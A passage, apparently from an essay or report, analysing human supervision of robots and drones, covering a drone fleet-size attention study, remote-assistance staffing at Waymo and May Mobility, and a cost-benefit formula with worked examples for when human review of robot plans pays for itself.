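*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how fleet size affects a person's attention. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. The drones flew autonomously, but the pilots could change their routes or take over. Each drone was active for about 263 seconds, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds, which gives a fan-out (the number of drones one person can manage at once) of about five.

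The researchers paused the simulation, hid the screen and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On the drones' status, the pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Their workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Larger fleets still inspected more, from roughly 200 points with 5 drones to 380 with 10 and 480 with 15. Because there were only 532 points in all, the largest fleet may have been limited by how few were left as well as by the pilots' attention.

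With more drones, pilots stopped trying to improve the routes and mostly dealt with alerts. A company that judged only by output would have chosen 15 drones, even though the pilots knew much less about what the drones were doing. Six people are too few for precise figures, but the drop between 5 and 10 drones is large and matches what the pilots said. Most of the professionals thought 5 drones was realistic outside a simulator.

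At the other extreme, Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Working nonstop all week, they would have at most 106 seconds for each of the week's 400,000 rides, which average about ten miles. That might be enough time to approve one route per ride, but not every lane change. Waymo can manage with so few agents because its cars don't need a person's approval for each ride.

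Reviewers also need rest. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, which leaves just under seven hours of active work in a shift. At five shifts a week, a company would need about five employees to staff one reviewer's desk around the clock.

### Jobs nobody can plan in advance

Requiring a person to approve every plan doesn't work for some jobs. Nobody can plan in advance exactly how to catch a falling cup, and there is no time to ask for approval once it falls. A robot searching a cupboard can't list its later steps until it has opened the door. When drones in the study by Xu and colleagues lost their GPS signal, pilots flew them by hand to a more open space, a detour that no route approved before take-off could have included.

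Stopping is sometimes acceptable. If remote help can't solve the problem, Motional's cars stay in a safe position and the company may send someone to the vehicle, but the passenger still doesn't get the ride as planned.

The jobs a robot can't take on because of the approval rule are easy to overlook, since its success rate doesn't include them. Suppose a company has 100 jobs a day and gives its robot the 80 that the robot can plan in advance. If the robot completes 76, it succeeds in 95% of the jobs it attempts but does only 76% of the work the company wanted. To compare robots fairly, a buyer should count the excluded jobs.

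The robot can do some of these jobs if the owner approves limits instead of a full plan. For example, the owner could allow it to open any kitchen cupboard but not to move anything made of glass. The robot could then search without planning every step in advance, and the owner would only have to decide whether it may move glass objects.

### When a review pays for itself

The earlier formula for what review saves, *p* × *d* × *f* × *L*, combined faults that the plan doesn't show with faults that the reviewer overlooks. It is more useful here to separate them. Let *v* be the share of harmful errors that are visible in the plan, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices a visible one, and *c* the cost of one review. Review then pays for itself when

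*p* × *v* × *d* × *f* × *L* > *c*

As before, *p* is the chance of a harmful error, *f* the chance that a correction works and *L* the loss it avoids.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *v* is 0.6, *d* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.8. Their product is 0.0168, so about one review in 60 prevents a loss. If a reviewer earns €30 an hour and takes 30 seconds, *c* is €0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.0168 gives a break-even loss of about €15. Review would be worthwhile for a robot that might break a €40 vase but not for one that might break a €3 mug.

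Reviewers also reject good plans. If they do this to a share *g* of the good ones, and each false rejection costs *k* in extra work, the condition becomes

*p* × *v* × *d* × *f* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *g* × *k*

People in the ball-carrying experiment by Chen and colleagues rejected about 12% of correct plans. If each of these rejections costs €1, the equivalent of two minutes of the reviewer's time, the break-even loss rises to about €22. If each one means giving up a job worth €5, the break-even loss rises to about €49. A reviewer who rejects every plan that looks slightly odd can therefore cost more than the errors would.

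The result is very sensitive to some of the other values. Each row below changes one thing in the original example:

| Change | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | €15 |
| The robot's time is worth €10 an hour, and it waits 54 seconds per review | €24 |
| The reviewer notices only 20% of visible errors | €52 |
| The robot carries out only 10% of corrections | €119 |
| Only one plan in 200 leads to a harmful error | €149 |
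| Software selects plans of which a quarter lead to a harmful error | €3 |

The values are invented, but they show why a better planner weakens the case for reviewing every plan. If one plan in 200 contains a harmful error, the same review is worthwhile only if an error does ten times as much harm. Asking a person to review only doubtful plans strengthens the case for review, because those plans are more likely to be wrong.

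The method with a lower break-even loss isn't always the better choice. Suppose that watching a simulation raises *v* from 0.6 to 0.8 but makes each review cost €0.40. The break-even loss rises from €15 to €18, so reading the text is better when errors cost little. For errors that cost €100, however, reading the text saves €1.43 per plan after the cost of review, while watching a simulation saves €1.84.

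A company that requires approval for every job gives up the jobs that can't be planned in advance, and their value offsets some of what review saves. In the example with 100 jobs a day, text review of the 80 jobs that can be planned would save about €114 a day if each error cost €100. Losing the other 20 would outweigh that saving if they were worth more than €5.70 each, after subtracting the damage the robot might do in them. In that case the company would do better to approve plans for the 80 and set limits for the rest.
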